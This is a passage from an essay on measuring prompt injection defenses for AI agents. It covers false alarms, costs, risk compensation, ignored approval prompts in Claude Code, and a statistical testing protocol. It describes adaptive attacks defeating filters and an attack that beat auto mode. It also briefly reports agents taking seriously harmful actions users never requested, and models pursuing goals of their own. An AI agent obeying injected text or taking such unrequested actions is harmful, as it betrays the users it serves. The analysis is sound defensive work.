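| Harmless pop-ups from another test, with the list | 0.0% | 42.1% |

The retrained detector had probably learned to recognise pop-ups more than malicious content. The attack success rate alone, which fell from about 90% to 0%, would suggest that the retraining had solved the problem.

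A defense can raise many false alarms and still protect poorly. DeAction, a guard that checks each proposed action against the user's task, stopped 43 of 60 harmless runs by agents that used a page's list of buttons and links. On the same type of agent, it lowered the success rate of fixed attacks only from 89.3% to 70.4%. The other detectors raised no alarms in the harmless runs, but those runs used easy cases: clean pages and pages with a cookie banner.

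### Why most alarms can be false

Attacks are rare in most traffic, so most alarms can be false even if a detector makes few mistakes. Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection software, which spots break-ins, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He concluded that the false alarm rate limits such software more than its ability to spot attacks does.

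Suppose a company's agents read one million items, of which 100 are attacks. A detector catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.4% of everything else. It raises 95 true alarms and about 4,000 false ones, so only 2.3% of its 4,095 alarms are real. In general, if b is the share of items that are attacks, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

b(1 − m) / (b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f)

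Catching every attack would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 2.3% to 2.4%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 0.4% to 0.04% would raise it to 19%. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 harmless items.

If a test had equal numbers of attacks and harmless items, 99.6% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. A buyer who hears that nearly all of a product's alarms are correct should therefore ask what share of the test items were attacks.

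The burden depends on who handles the alarms. If each user's agent reads 50 of the million items, about four in five users will see no false alarms. But a security team that takes two minutes to review each alarm will need about 136 hours to find the 95 real attacks. Because so few alarms are real, manual review is a poor plan for traffic like this, but the detector can still be useful because software can respond to an alarm without a person reading it.

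### Delay, computing and staff time

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) compared how many tokens GPT-4o agents use on AgentDojo under different defenses. On the median task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. A sanitizer, which cleans each tool result before the agent reads it, used 0.51 times as many input tokens but 2.67 times as many output tokens. The paper emphasizes the sanitizer's input savings, but a team that spends mostly on output tokens would save little by choosing it over CaMeL.

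In Narisetty and colleagues' test, an agent with Progent made about 15 times as many model calls per task, because a model wrote a policy at the start and updated it around each tool call. The bill may have grown by less than that, since a short policy check may use far fewer tokens than one of the agent's own steps. But calls made one after another add delay. If a task normally takes four half-second calls, making 60 instead would add 28 seconds. A user might accept that delay when making a payment but not when checking the time of her next meeting.

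Rules also take time to write. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their AgentDyn tests because it would have needed extensive policies for each group of tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that CaMeL also needs better documentation than most tools have. An ordinary agent can call a tool and see what comes back, but CaMeL's privileged model has to write a program that handles the result before seeing it. Developers therefore have to describe the format of every tool's output in advance. The paper calls this a modest, one-time job for a given set of tools. That seems fair for a stable product, but a team that adds tools every week would have to keep doing it.

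### The trade-off between protection and utility

Yin and colleagues plotted the utility of seven defenses against how often a trained attacking model beat them, averaged over 13 sets of tasks. None did well on both measures, because the defenses that resisted attacks better also blocked harmless text and lost much of their utility, while those that preserved utility were easy to break.

The pattern is plausible for defenses that judge text, but the seven defenses were all filters, prompt wording or tools that clean the input, and none restricted an agent's actions. In tests by Ma and colleagues, ROPE, a value-tracking defense that some of them designed, came closer to combining protection with utility. On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, it lowered clean utility only from 46.7% to 43.3% and reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks from 59.1% to 2.9%. On Gemini-2.5-Flash, however, clean utility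 fell from 36.7% to 25.0%. The attacker in these tests was also weaker than the strongest ones other researchers have used, so the result is encouraging but not settled.

Yin and colleagues plot each defense as a single point, but most filters could appear at many points, depending on the threshold above which they block an item. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless items. Plotting the two rates for every threshold gives the filter's trade-off curve, and the threshold a team chooses is its operating point. Changing the threshold only moves the filter along this curve, so catching more attacks without blocking more harmless items requires a better filter.

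### Cheaper defenses and newer models

Some defenses barely affect legitimate users. Reminder, the simplest defense Ma and colleagues tested, adds a sentence to each tool result telling the agent not to follow instructions in it. On DeepSeek-v4-Flash, it left clean utility at 89.5% and cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 16.5% to 5.9%. PIGuard halved clean utility on that model and cut the attack success rate only to 10.5%. Reminder also beat PIGuard on both measures on GPT-5.4-mini, so a team using either model could rule out PIGuard without deciding how much utility to give up for security. However, PIGuard protected GPT-4o-mini better than Reminder did. Nasr and colleagues' larger searches broke similar prompt-wording defenses, so Reminder is a sensible first layer but needs stronger defenses behind it.

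*Clouding the Mirror* (Koide, Nakano and Chiba, 2026) tested a low-cost combination of defenses for models that detect phishing sites. The defenses mark the page as untrusted, look up the brand's real web addresses and check the format of the model's answer. The table shows the share of 250 legitimate sites that each model wrongly classified as phishing.

| Model | Simple prompt | With the defenses |
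|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.5% | 25.2% |

On GPT-5, the defenses nearly eliminated successful attacks in the main test without adding false alarms. They took up about 3 of the 14.7 seconds spent on each site, and the extra text in the prompt cost less than a tenth of a cent. But the same defenses made Gemma 3 flag a quarter of legitimate sites. Koide and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt, so their results are better evidence that a defense can place little burden on legitimate users than that it will keep working.

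A defense that the model itself has to apply seems to reduce task completion less when the model is stronger. According to Narisetty and colleagues' summary, CaMeL's developers reported that OpenAI's o3 completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. The five cheaper models in Ma and colleagues' tests dropped by 25 to 51 points, compared with 7 for o3. This may be because o3 is better at writing the programs that CaMeL needs, but the two teams' tests also differed in other ways that may explain part of the difference.

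A stronger model can't recover text that a filter has deleted. When Ma and colleagues tried PIGuard on the larger DeepSeek-v4-Pro, clean utility fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. A team upgrading its model should therefore measure the loss again rather than assume it has shrunk.

### Choosing an operating point on one's own traffic

Suppose the email assistant's filter has three possible thresholds, and 10 of every 100,000 incoming emails are attacks. The current threshold has the miss rate and false alarm rate from the original test. The rates for the other two thresholds are also invented.

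| Setting | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Attacks caught | Harmless emails flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 40% | 0.4% | 6 | 400 |
| Current | 20% | 2% | 8 | 2,000 |
| Strict | 10% | 8% | 9 | 8,000 |

Moving from loose to current catches two more attacks and flags 1,600 more harmless emails, or 800 for each extra attack caught. Moving from current to strict catches one more attack and flags another 6,000 harmless emails. The assistant obeys only 30% of attack emails, so it would have ignored most of these attacks anyway. If that rate holds for the extra attacks caught, the team flags about 2,700 more harmless emails for each successful attack prevented by the first move, and 20,000 for each one prevented by the second.

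Whether 2,700 is too many depends on what happens to a flagged email. If the filter deletes it, the user may lose an invoice or a job offer, and the loose setting is probably the right one. If the flag only stops the assistant from sending or sharing anything until it has cleared that email from its context, most users asking for a summary won't notice, and the team can use a stricter setting. The filter can also be stricter when the payment tool is available than when the assistant can only read.

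The team should measure these rates on its own mail. It can run the filter for a few weeks in a mode that logs the emails it would have blocked but lets them through, then read a sample of the logged emails. This is easier than measuring protection, because teams have plenty of harmless email but usually few real attacks. Measuring a rate as low as 0.4% takes a large sample, since 1,000 harmless emails would produce only about four false alarms.

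The sample should cover different kinds of user, because false alarms may fall mostly on a few of them. A 2% average false alarm rate could mean one flagged email in fifty for everybody, or almost none for most people and half the inbox for someone in IT support, whose colleagues send instructions all day. The team can find such users by counting flags per person, and give them a different threshold or a defense that doesn't depend on an email's wording.

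## When does a weak defense make people less safe?

A team can measure failed tasks and false alarms by testing a defense, but a test won't show how people act differently once they trust it. If the email assistant's owner hears that its filter cuts successful attacks by 80%, she may connect her bank account, stop reading what the assistant sends and put off the address-book rule. She could then end up less safe than she was without the filter, even though it still works as well as it did in the test.

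### Feeling safe and being safe

Bruce Schneier's *Beyond Security Theater* (2009) defines security theater as measures that reassure people "without doing anything to actually improve their security". One example is the National Guard troops who stood with unloaded guns in US airports after the attacks of September 2001. Schneier objects that such measures use up money that could pay for something better, and that they tend to respond to the details of the last attack. Confiscating liquids at airports, for example, helps only if the next attackers also plan to use liquids.

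By that definition, a filter that stops even a few attacks isn't theater. Glaskowsky (2008), in *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, defines theater more loosely, as something that makes people feel safer without significantly improving their security. Model Armor would probably qualify as theater under this definition, because it lowered the fixed attack's success rate on Gemini-2.5 Pro only from 30% to 28%. PIGuard is harder to classify, because it stopped that attack completely but let 71% of the attacks found by search succeed.

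*In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) argues that security theater, which Schneier had often dismissed as a waste, can help people who are more afraid than they need to be. Some hospitals put a bracelet on each newborn that sets off an alarm if someone carries the baby out of the ward. A US baby's chance of being abducted was about 1 in 375,000, so the bracelets could prevent very few abductions, but they cost little and let mothers relax. Schneier judges a measure by whether it brings people's sense of security closer to the facts. If it makes them feel safer than they are, it leads to bad decisions.

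A weak prompt injection filter could pass that test at a company that bans an assistant that only drafts replies and can't open anything private. The company is probably too worried, and having the filter might lead it to try a useful tool, though an accurate account of the risk would do the same for less money. Many owners of more powerful agents already seem too relaxed, and reassuring them can only make them underestimate the risk more.

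Reassurance can also become false later. Glaskowsky reports that an audience member at one of Schneier's talks said that if a danger grows, people still feel reassured and underestimate it. This is a particular problem with prompt injection, because an attacker can adapt to a filter after its owner has stopped thinking about it.

Schneier adds that security theater can protect an institution from lawsuits, since a jury may side with a frightened parent regardless of the statistics. A company might likewise buy a filter mainly to show its auditors that it has one. The purchase may make sense for the company, but it doesn't help a customer whose tax documents the assistant forwards to an attacker.

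### How a defense raises exposure

False reassurance causes harm mainly by leading teams to grant more permissions. A team that had refused to connect a payment tool may connect it because "we have a filter now", and injected instructions from any untrusted channel could then trigger payments.

Users also check the assistant's work less. Its owner might read every outgoing email in the first week and none by the third because nothing has gone wrong, even though that may be because nobody has attacked her yet rather than because the filter works.

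A weak defense can also lead people to postpone better protection, which is harder to notice because nothing gets worse. In the invented test, the filter left the attack success rate at 6%, and adding the address-book rule would have lowered it to 1.2%. If managers think the filter has solved the problem and cancel work on the rule, the rate stays at 6%.

A defense can make people less safe by annoying them as well as by reassuring them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask most users for permission before it ran a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Someone who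 switches prompts off because so many are pointless will also miss any that matter.

### The break-even point

A simple formula shows how much extra exposure cancels a defense's benefit. Let E be the agent's exposure, meaning the number of attacks that reach it multiplied by the average damage a successful one does. If attacks succeed with probability p, the expected harm is E × p. Suppose a defense cuts p by a fraction r, and the owner responds by letting exposure grow by a factor of g. The expected harm is now

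g × E × p × (1 − r)

This equals the original harm when g(1 − r) = 1, so the break-even growth in exposure is

g = 1/(1 − r)

The filter cut the attack success rate from 30% to 6%, a relative reduction (r) of 80%, so a fivefold increase in exposure would cancel its benefit. Exposure would grow that much if the assistant started reading twice as much outside text and a successful attack could do two and a half times as much damage.

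| Cut in attack success | Growth in exposure that cancels it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 times |
| 20% | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 95% | 20 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

It takes much less carelessness to cancel out the benefit of a weak defense than of a strong one. Model Armor's cut from 30% to 28% is a reduction of about 7%, so an owner who increased exposure by more than about 7% because of it would be worse off.

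The break-even point also depends on the attacker. PIGuard cuts the success rate of attacks found by search from 100% to 71%, so its break-even point against them is only 1.4. If an owner tripled her exposure because she saw PIGuard stop every fixed attack, she would still be safe from those attacks, but her expected harm from an attacker who ran the search would be about twice what it was without the defense (3 × 0.71 = 2.1).

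The worst outcomes come from believing an inflated figure. Suppose an owner is content with her current level of risk, and therefore increases exposure by exactly as much as she thinks the defense allows. If she believes it cuts attack success by a fraction b when it really cuts it by r, her expected harm changes by a factor of

(1 − r)/(1 − b)

If she believes the defense blocks 80% of attacks and it actually blocks 29%, her expected harm is about three and a half times what it was with no defense. If she had known the true figure, her expected harm would have stayed the same. A vendor who exaggerates can therefore do more damage than one who accurately describes a weak product.

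The formula measures only harm. Owners usually benefit from giving an agent more to do, so passing the break-even point doesn't by itself make the defense a mistake.

### Do people take more risks when they feel protected?

Whether owners behave this way is an empirical question, which researchers in other fields have debated for fifty years under the name of risk compensation. The strongest version is Gerald Wilde's 1982 theory of risk homeostasis, in which people have a target level of risk and take more chances whenever a safety device brings them below it.

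In the best-known study, the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that US car safety standards had no overall effect because drivers responded by driving less carefully. *Give PrEP a chance*, a critique of the risk compensation idea in HIV prevention, states that later work proved his results wrong.

Seatbelt laws give researchers a better test, because riskier driving should kill more pedestrians and cyclists, whom seatbelts don't protect. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that wearing seatbelts reduced traffic deaths overall, with no significant support for compensation. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) added 22 years of data. It found that the stricter laws, which let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, cut deaths among people in vehicles by 5% to 9%. Its main analyses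 showed no clear change in deaths among everyone else. But when Anderson and colleagues weighted states by population, three of four analyses linked upgrading a weaker law to a strict one with more deaths outside the vehicle, which fits compensation.

The evidence on bicycle helmets is also mixed. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, fitted people with an eye tracker mounted on either a helmet or a baseball cap. The helmet group took more risks in a laboratory task, even though a helmet offered no protection in it. That result may not carry over to the road. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, a review of meta-analyses, describes a study in which adjusting for supposed risk compensation barely changed the estimated benefit of helmets. The literature review in *Are car safety systems associated with more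 speeding violations?* cites one study in which helmets had no effect on cyclists' speed and another in which men rode faster with them but women didn't.

The closest evidence from computing concerns antivirus software. In *The Case against Commercial Antivirus Software*, Jardine (2020) surveyed 1,072 people and found that users of commercial antivirus products were more likely than non-users to report a security incident in the past year. The difference shrank by about seven percentage points with each year of use. This could be because antivirus software alerts people to incidents they would otherwise have missed, or because people buy it after an incident. Jardine adjusted for both, but a survey of self-reported incidents can't rule them out, and he describes his results as a test of "preliminary plausibility". Other researchers call risk homeostasis in information security, the idea that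 people offset added protection by taking more risks, "an under-explored topic". In *Risk homeostasis in information security*, Renaud and Warkentin (2017) examine how hard it is to confirm that the effect exists.

No published study appears to have measured risk compensation among people who adopt prompt injection defenses. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) uses risk homeostasis as an analogy, but its subject is groups of language models. Researchers could measure the effect by giving a defense to a random half of a company's teams and recording which permissions every team grants over the next few months.

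The traffic studies suggest that compensation offsets at most part of a safety measure's benefit, and none shows anything like the fivefold increase that would cancel an 80% cut. But they may be a poor guide to agents, because an agent's owner can connect a whole mailbox with one click or run ten agents instead of one, while a driver can't easily drive five times as far. Near misses also remind drivers of danger frequently, but an agent's owner may see no sign of an injection, whether it fails or quietly succeeds. It is reasonable to plan for some compensation and to check the permissions people actually grant.

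### Approval prompts that people stop reading

Many owners rely on a person approving each step as a defense. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so a careful reader would also approve nearly all of them, and the high rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, so they do read some things.

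Anthropic also tested attention directly. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt's text changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. None of these commands ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier, which replaces the user's approval. The last row of the table applies the break-even formula to the results.

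| | Testers | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands stopped | 143 (13.6%) | 937 (89.0%) |
| Dangerous commands missed | 910 | 116 |
| Growth in exposure that cancels the benefit | 1.16 times | 9.1 times |

Human approval at this level is a very weak defense. A team that gives an agent access to its production servers because "a person approves every command" has almost certainly raised its exposure by more than 16%.

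Fatigue explains only part of the problem. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Even fresh testers missed about five out of six, so shorter sessions wouldn't solve the problem.

Keeping the human prompt as a second layer behind the classifier would also have helped very little. Of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, the testers stopped 6, or about 5%. That is less than half the share they stopped overall, which suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to catch.

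The company was evaluating its own product and published the trial in the announcement that made auto mode the default, so it had a strong interest in this result. The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs and had nothing to lose if it broke, so people guarding their own files might do better. On the other hand, people often take more care than usual when they know someone is evaluating them. These doubts are unlikely to reverse a difference as large as the one between 13.6% and 89%, but the exact figures may not carry over to other workplaces. The trial also used obviously dangerous commands, whereas an attacker would try to make a command look routine, and both people and the classifier might then do worse.

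Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the trial because users weren't randomly assigned to a mode and a model graded the harm.

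Exposure seems to grow when people switch. In teams and businesses that adopted auto mode, its users complete about 25% more code changes, and the company promotes the feature as a way to leave agents running for hours. But misses fell almost eightfold in the trial, from 910 to 116, so exposure would have to grow almost eightfold to cancel the gain. An extra 25% is far less than that, although a count of code changes doesn't measure whether users also gave their agents access to more valuable systems.

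### A result of zero and its sequel

The August announcement also includes a result that could easily reassure readers too much. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode. The result was the same for Fable 5 and Sonnet 5. About three weeks later, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode. Rehberger says it works 80% of the time.

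Both results can be correct. Trajectory Labs used attacks tuned against an older model, whereas Rehberger looked for weaknesses in auto mode itself. Willison later agreed with a reader that Rehberger's attack wasn't prompt injection in the classic sense, because the model never followed an attacker's instructions. The zero is therefore still valid for the kind of attack it covers, but an owner who took it to mean that outsiders couldn't harm her through the agent would have been wrong.

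The zero was also weak evidence for auto mode, even apart from the statistical limits of a run of zeros. With auto mode off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or about two attempts in 2,160, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop.

In a few of Rehberger's runs, the agent noticed that something was wrong and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the attempt. A defense can therefore make an attack worse even if people don't change their behavior.

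Anthropic states the feature's limits plainly to people who look for them. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, reports that Anthropic described auto mode to Rehberger as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, and named operating-system isolation and control over network traffic as the real boundary. Anthropic's product documentation, *Permission modes*, warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations.

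The publicity was less careful than the documentation. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, quotes one member of the Claude Code team telling him that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack" and another joking that the announcement should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta". Far more people probably see remarks like these than read the documentation, and those who see them are more likely to give an agent access it shouldn't have.

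### Is 95% a failing grade?

In 2025 Willison wrote that he was deeply suspicious of products that promise to catch 95% of prompt injections, because "in web application security 95% is very much a failing grade". A website that blocked 95% of SQL injections would still be open to anyone willing to try a few dozen variations, and its developers would have no excuse, since parameterised queries block all SQL injections. When auto mode first appeared, Willison (2026) added in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that he didn't trust protections that rely on AI, because they can produce different results from the same input. He preferred a sandbox that uses fixed rules to restrict access to files and network connections.

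Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the standard reply that a classifier "doesn't need to be flawless to be valuable". An early version missed 17% of a set of real actions that went further than the user wanted. Anthropic argued that whether this is acceptable depends on the alternative. Auto mode is a large improvement for someone who would otherwise switch off every check, but "arguably a regression" for someone who reads each command carefully. The trial suggests that the second group is small. *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7*, a post by an outside commentator, similarly says that auto mode isn't entirely safe but is much safer than skipping permissions, and that many people were already clicking "yes" without thinking.

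Willison has since moved some way towards this position. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) describes a public challenge to extract a secret by email from an assistant running on Opus 4.6. All 6,000 attempts failed, and he accepts that training has made such attacks much harder. He still wouldn't use an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage, because somebody more skilled might get through. In August he also agreed that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but pointed out that it had let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

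The remaining disagreement is mostly about what the owner would do without the defense. Suppose an agent can already send email and its owner doesn't plan to change that. A filter that actually stops 95% of attacks cuts her expected harm to a twentieth of what it was. Now suppose an assistant can only draft messages, and the team is considering letting it send them because the filter is so good. An injection currently can't make it send anything. The break-even formula doesn't work here because exposure to that harm starts at zero, so any attack that gets past the filter causes a loss the team didn't face before.

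Willison's standard is therefore right when a team uses a defense to justify giving an agent a new permission, but too strict when the agent has that permission anyway. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts switched off, so many people already run agents that have the permissions a defense might be used to justify. But a month after adding a defense to such an agent, a team may use it to justify letting the agent do more.

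### Signs of an honest partial defense

A buyer can look first for a stated threat model, which is an account of the dangers a defense is meant to cover. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: too much initiative, honest mistakes, prompt injection, and a model pursuing goals of its own. It says it tuned the classifier for the first two. A team mainly worried about attacks in strangers' emails can see from this that it should ask for separate evidence on injection, which it could not have learned from a claim like "stops AI threats".

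An honest vendor also publishes a miss rate and describes the test behind it. The 17% came from 52 real actions, so it represents about nine misses and could easily have been 10% or 30%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the miss rate was 5.7%. In a later test with attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, the rate fell from 12% to 7% after improvements, but Anthropic cautions against treating the 7% as the rate on real traffic. A buyer can put these rates into the break-even formula. At a 17% miss rate, exposure can grow about sixfold before the benefit is gone, and at 7% about fourteenfold, if the buyer's attackers resemble those in the test.

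The last sign is that no permission depends on the defense alone, which is more up to the owner than the vendor. Rehberger recommends running unattended coding agents in a container or virtual machine, restricting their network connections, and keeping passwords and keys out of their reach, and Willison endorses this advice. If the classifier then misses an attack, the attacker can take much less.

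The team with the email assistant can check this by asking which permissions it would withdraw if the filter stopped working. If it would withdraw permission to make payments, then the filter is the only protection for payments, and the team should add another restriction, such as a fixed list of payees, before giving the assistant that permission.

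## How can a team show that a defense reduces risk?

Before the team relies on a list of payees or any other defense, it needs evidence that the defense works. It can't get that evidence by observing that the assistant is secure. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) explains that one successful attack proves a system insecure, but years without one don't prove it secure, because the attack may not have happened yet. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. This neither shows that the password is safe nor refutes the advice against such passwords, since somebody could still guess it tomorrow.

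The same asymmetry makes useless defenses hard to remove. Refuting the claim that a measure is necessary for security would require identifying a system that is secure without it, which nobody can do. People may therefore add measures in response to new attacks, but no observation can give them a reason to drop one. One of Herley's examples is the rule that every account needs its own strong password, which might require a person with 100 accounts to memorise 4,525 random bits. A team that adds a filter after every new attack could likewise end up with an assistant that finishes few tasks, and no way to tell which filters matter.

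The milder claim that a defense "improves security" is nearly as hard to refute. Suppose assistants with the filter suffer as many incidents as assistants without it. A supporter can reply that the filter is a backup that matters only when the main defense fails, that attackers may be using an easier route for now, or that attacks may be too rare for a difference to show. Any of these could be true, but a claim that no result could refute isn't much use to a buyer.

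Herley recommends stating the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. For the filter, the team might write: "Against an attacker who can email the user, knows how the filter works and may try 50 messages per task, the filter at least halves the share of tasks in which the attacker succeeds." A test could show this claim to be false. The condition "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" wouldn't make the claim testable, because nobody could establish that the attacker had been motivated enough.

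A testable claim is limited to the stated attacker. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that security claims should develop as scientific theories do, through counterexamples. On that view, a successful attack in testing is a reason to fix the defense or narrow the claim, and then test again.

### A protocol

1. **Write down the claim, the attacker and the result that would refute the claim.** Say which channels the attacker can write to, what they know and what counts as success. Include a limit on cost, such as a fall in clean utility of no more than five points.
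2. **Run the same tasks in four conditions:** with and without the defense, and in each case with and without attacks.
3. **Tell the attacker how the defense works, and fix a budget in advance.** Allow the same number of attempts against the undefended system.
4. **Add human testers.** They may think of approaches that an automated search misses.
5. **Score what the system did,** such as whether an email left the outbox, and not a model's opinion of whether the attack worked.
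6. **Keep some scenarios unseen** by the defense's developers and by the attacker until the final test.
7. **Repeat the test** whenever the model, the prompts, the tools or the defense changes.

The team should do the first step before it sees any results. Otherwise it will be tempted to dismiss an attacker as unrealistic because the defense did poorly against it.

Choosing the attacker takes more care than step 3 suggests. Jia and colleagues found that developers of several defenses had measured attack success mainly with a single injected instruction, which a model can learn to ignore without learning to ignore others. They also point out that an attacker needs only one attack to work, so a defense should be judged by its result against the best attack. Ma and colleagues compared AutoDojo with four earlier adaptive attacks, giving each the same number of runs against GPT-4o-mini. The best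 of the four succeeded 5.7% of the time against the DataFilter defense, while AutoDojo succeeded 33.4% of the time. A tester who used only the earlier attacks would have underestimated the attack success rate against DataFilter by a factor of about six.

Defenses that restrict an agent's actions should be tested with different attacks, because getting past a text classifier may achieve nothing against them. Narisetty and colleagues propose four: text optimised against the component that enforces the rules, false labels about where content came from, attempts to talk the user into approving an action, and probes for indirect leaks. They also suggest recording how often the agent asks for approval, which seems wise because an agent could get a low attack success rate by asking about everything.

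Scoring can go wrong even when the attacks are good. Geng and colleagues used a model to judge whether attacks had succeeded, and a manual check of 100 verdicts found 98 correct. But when they ran the same tasks with no attack present, the judge still reported an average attack success rate of about 1%, and 3% on some sets of tasks, because a few ordinary answers resembled what an attacker would want. A team using that judge could not show that a defense had cut attack success from 1% to 0.1%. If an attack aims only to produce a false summary, there is no action to check, so scoring it may require a model judge. In that case, people should read a sample of the judge's verdicts, and runs without attacks can show how often it raises a false alarm.

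### The undefended baseline

Of the four conditions, vendors have the most reason to leave out the attack on the undefended system, because it can show that the attack rarely worked even without the defense. AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defense, so testing a filter that did nothing would also give an attack success rate close to zero.

When attacks almost never succeed against the undefended system, any relative reduction depends on one or two successes and means very little. The team needs to test the defense with attacks that work on the undefended system. If a serious search finds none, the team has learned something useful about the model, but it still has no evidence that the defense reduces risk.

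A vendor can also choose a baseline that is too weak, such as GPT-4o-mini, which AutoDojo attacks successfully more than half the time. The baseline should be the system the team would run if it rejected the defense, with the same model, prompts and tools.

The same product can give different results on the same benchmark. Ma and colleagues found that PIGuard stopped all of AgentDojo's fixed attacks on all five of their main models. Geng and colleagues ran PIGuard on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and measured an attack success rate of 15%, compared with 42% without a defense. The two groups protected different models and may have set up the filter differently. A team can use published figures to decide which defenses to try, but it still needs to test its own installation.

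### What a run of zeros proves

Suppose that no attack succeeds in n independent trials. If the true success rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If no attack succeeds in 720 trials, the upper limit on the true success rate is about 0.4%. A system with a true rate of 0.4% would still have no successful attacks in about one of every twenty such tests, so the test can't confidently rule out any rate below that.

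The formula counts 720 trials only if each one gives new information. The 720 attempts on Claude Code's auto mode were 72 scenarios run ten times each. If all ten repeats of a scenario always come out the same way, the test contains only 72 observations, and the limit rises to about 4%. The truth probably lies somewhere between. Let m be the number of repeats per scenario and ρ the correlation between their outcomes. The effective number of trials is then

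n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ten repeats and a correlation of 0.5, 720 attempts give about as much information as 131 independent ones, and the upper limit is 2.3%. The team can't estimate the correlation from a run in which no attack succeeded, because all the repeats agree whatever the correlation is. It has to estimate it from a test in which some attacks worked, such as the run without the defense.

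Repeats can also make a result look more precise than it is. Narisetty and colleagues ran their study three times and report an attack success rate of 4.2% with Progent, plus or minus 0.3 points. That margin reflects only how much the result varies when the same model attempts the same tasks again, not how much it would vary with different tasks, and the study used only eight user tasks in each of three applications. A team with a limited budget usually learns more from running 500 different scenarios once than from running 50 scenarios ten times.

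These limits apply only to attacks like those in the test. A limit of 0.4% means that attacks from the same source would rarely succeed, but a new technique could succeed more often, no matter how many trials the team ran with the old ones.

### Comparing two rates

Suppose the team adds the second filter considered earlier, and the number of successful attack emails falls from 30 to 24 out of 500. If these were two separate samples, the fall of 1.2 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 2.8 points, so it could easily be due to chance. But because the team used the same 500 emails both times, it can learn more by looking at which emails had a different result.

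Most of the emails had the same result in both runs, so they don't help show whether the second filter made a difference. If the filter had no effect, each email whose result changed would be equally likely to have changed in either direction. McNemar's test for paired results is based on this idea. The table shows two invented ways the total could have fallen from 30 to 24.

| | Steady assistant | Erratic assistant |
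|---|---|---|
| Emails that succeeded only before the change | 6 | 9 |
| Emails that succeeded only after the change | 0 | 3 |
| Chance of a split at least this uneven if the filter did nothing | 3% | 15% |

Six changes in the same direction are fairly good evidence that the defense helps the steady assistant, since six coin tosses all land the same way only 3% of the time. The same net improvement is much weaker evidence for the erratic one. The team can't tell these cases apart from the total alone, so it should keep the result for every email.

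Adaptive attacks have to be paired by scenario rather than by attack text, because the attacker writes different text when the defense is on. For each scenario, the team records whether the attacker succeeded within the budget, once with the defense on and once with it off. A search that makes 800 attempts on each of 80 scenarios therefore gives 80 pairs, not 64,000.

The number of trials needed depends on how small the rates are. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs approximately

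n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The table applies this to three defenses that each halve the attack success rate.

| Attack success rate | Separate attacks needed in each condition |
|---|---|
| 30% to 15% | about 120 |
| 4% to 2% | about 1,140 |
| 0.4% to 0.2% | about 11,700 |

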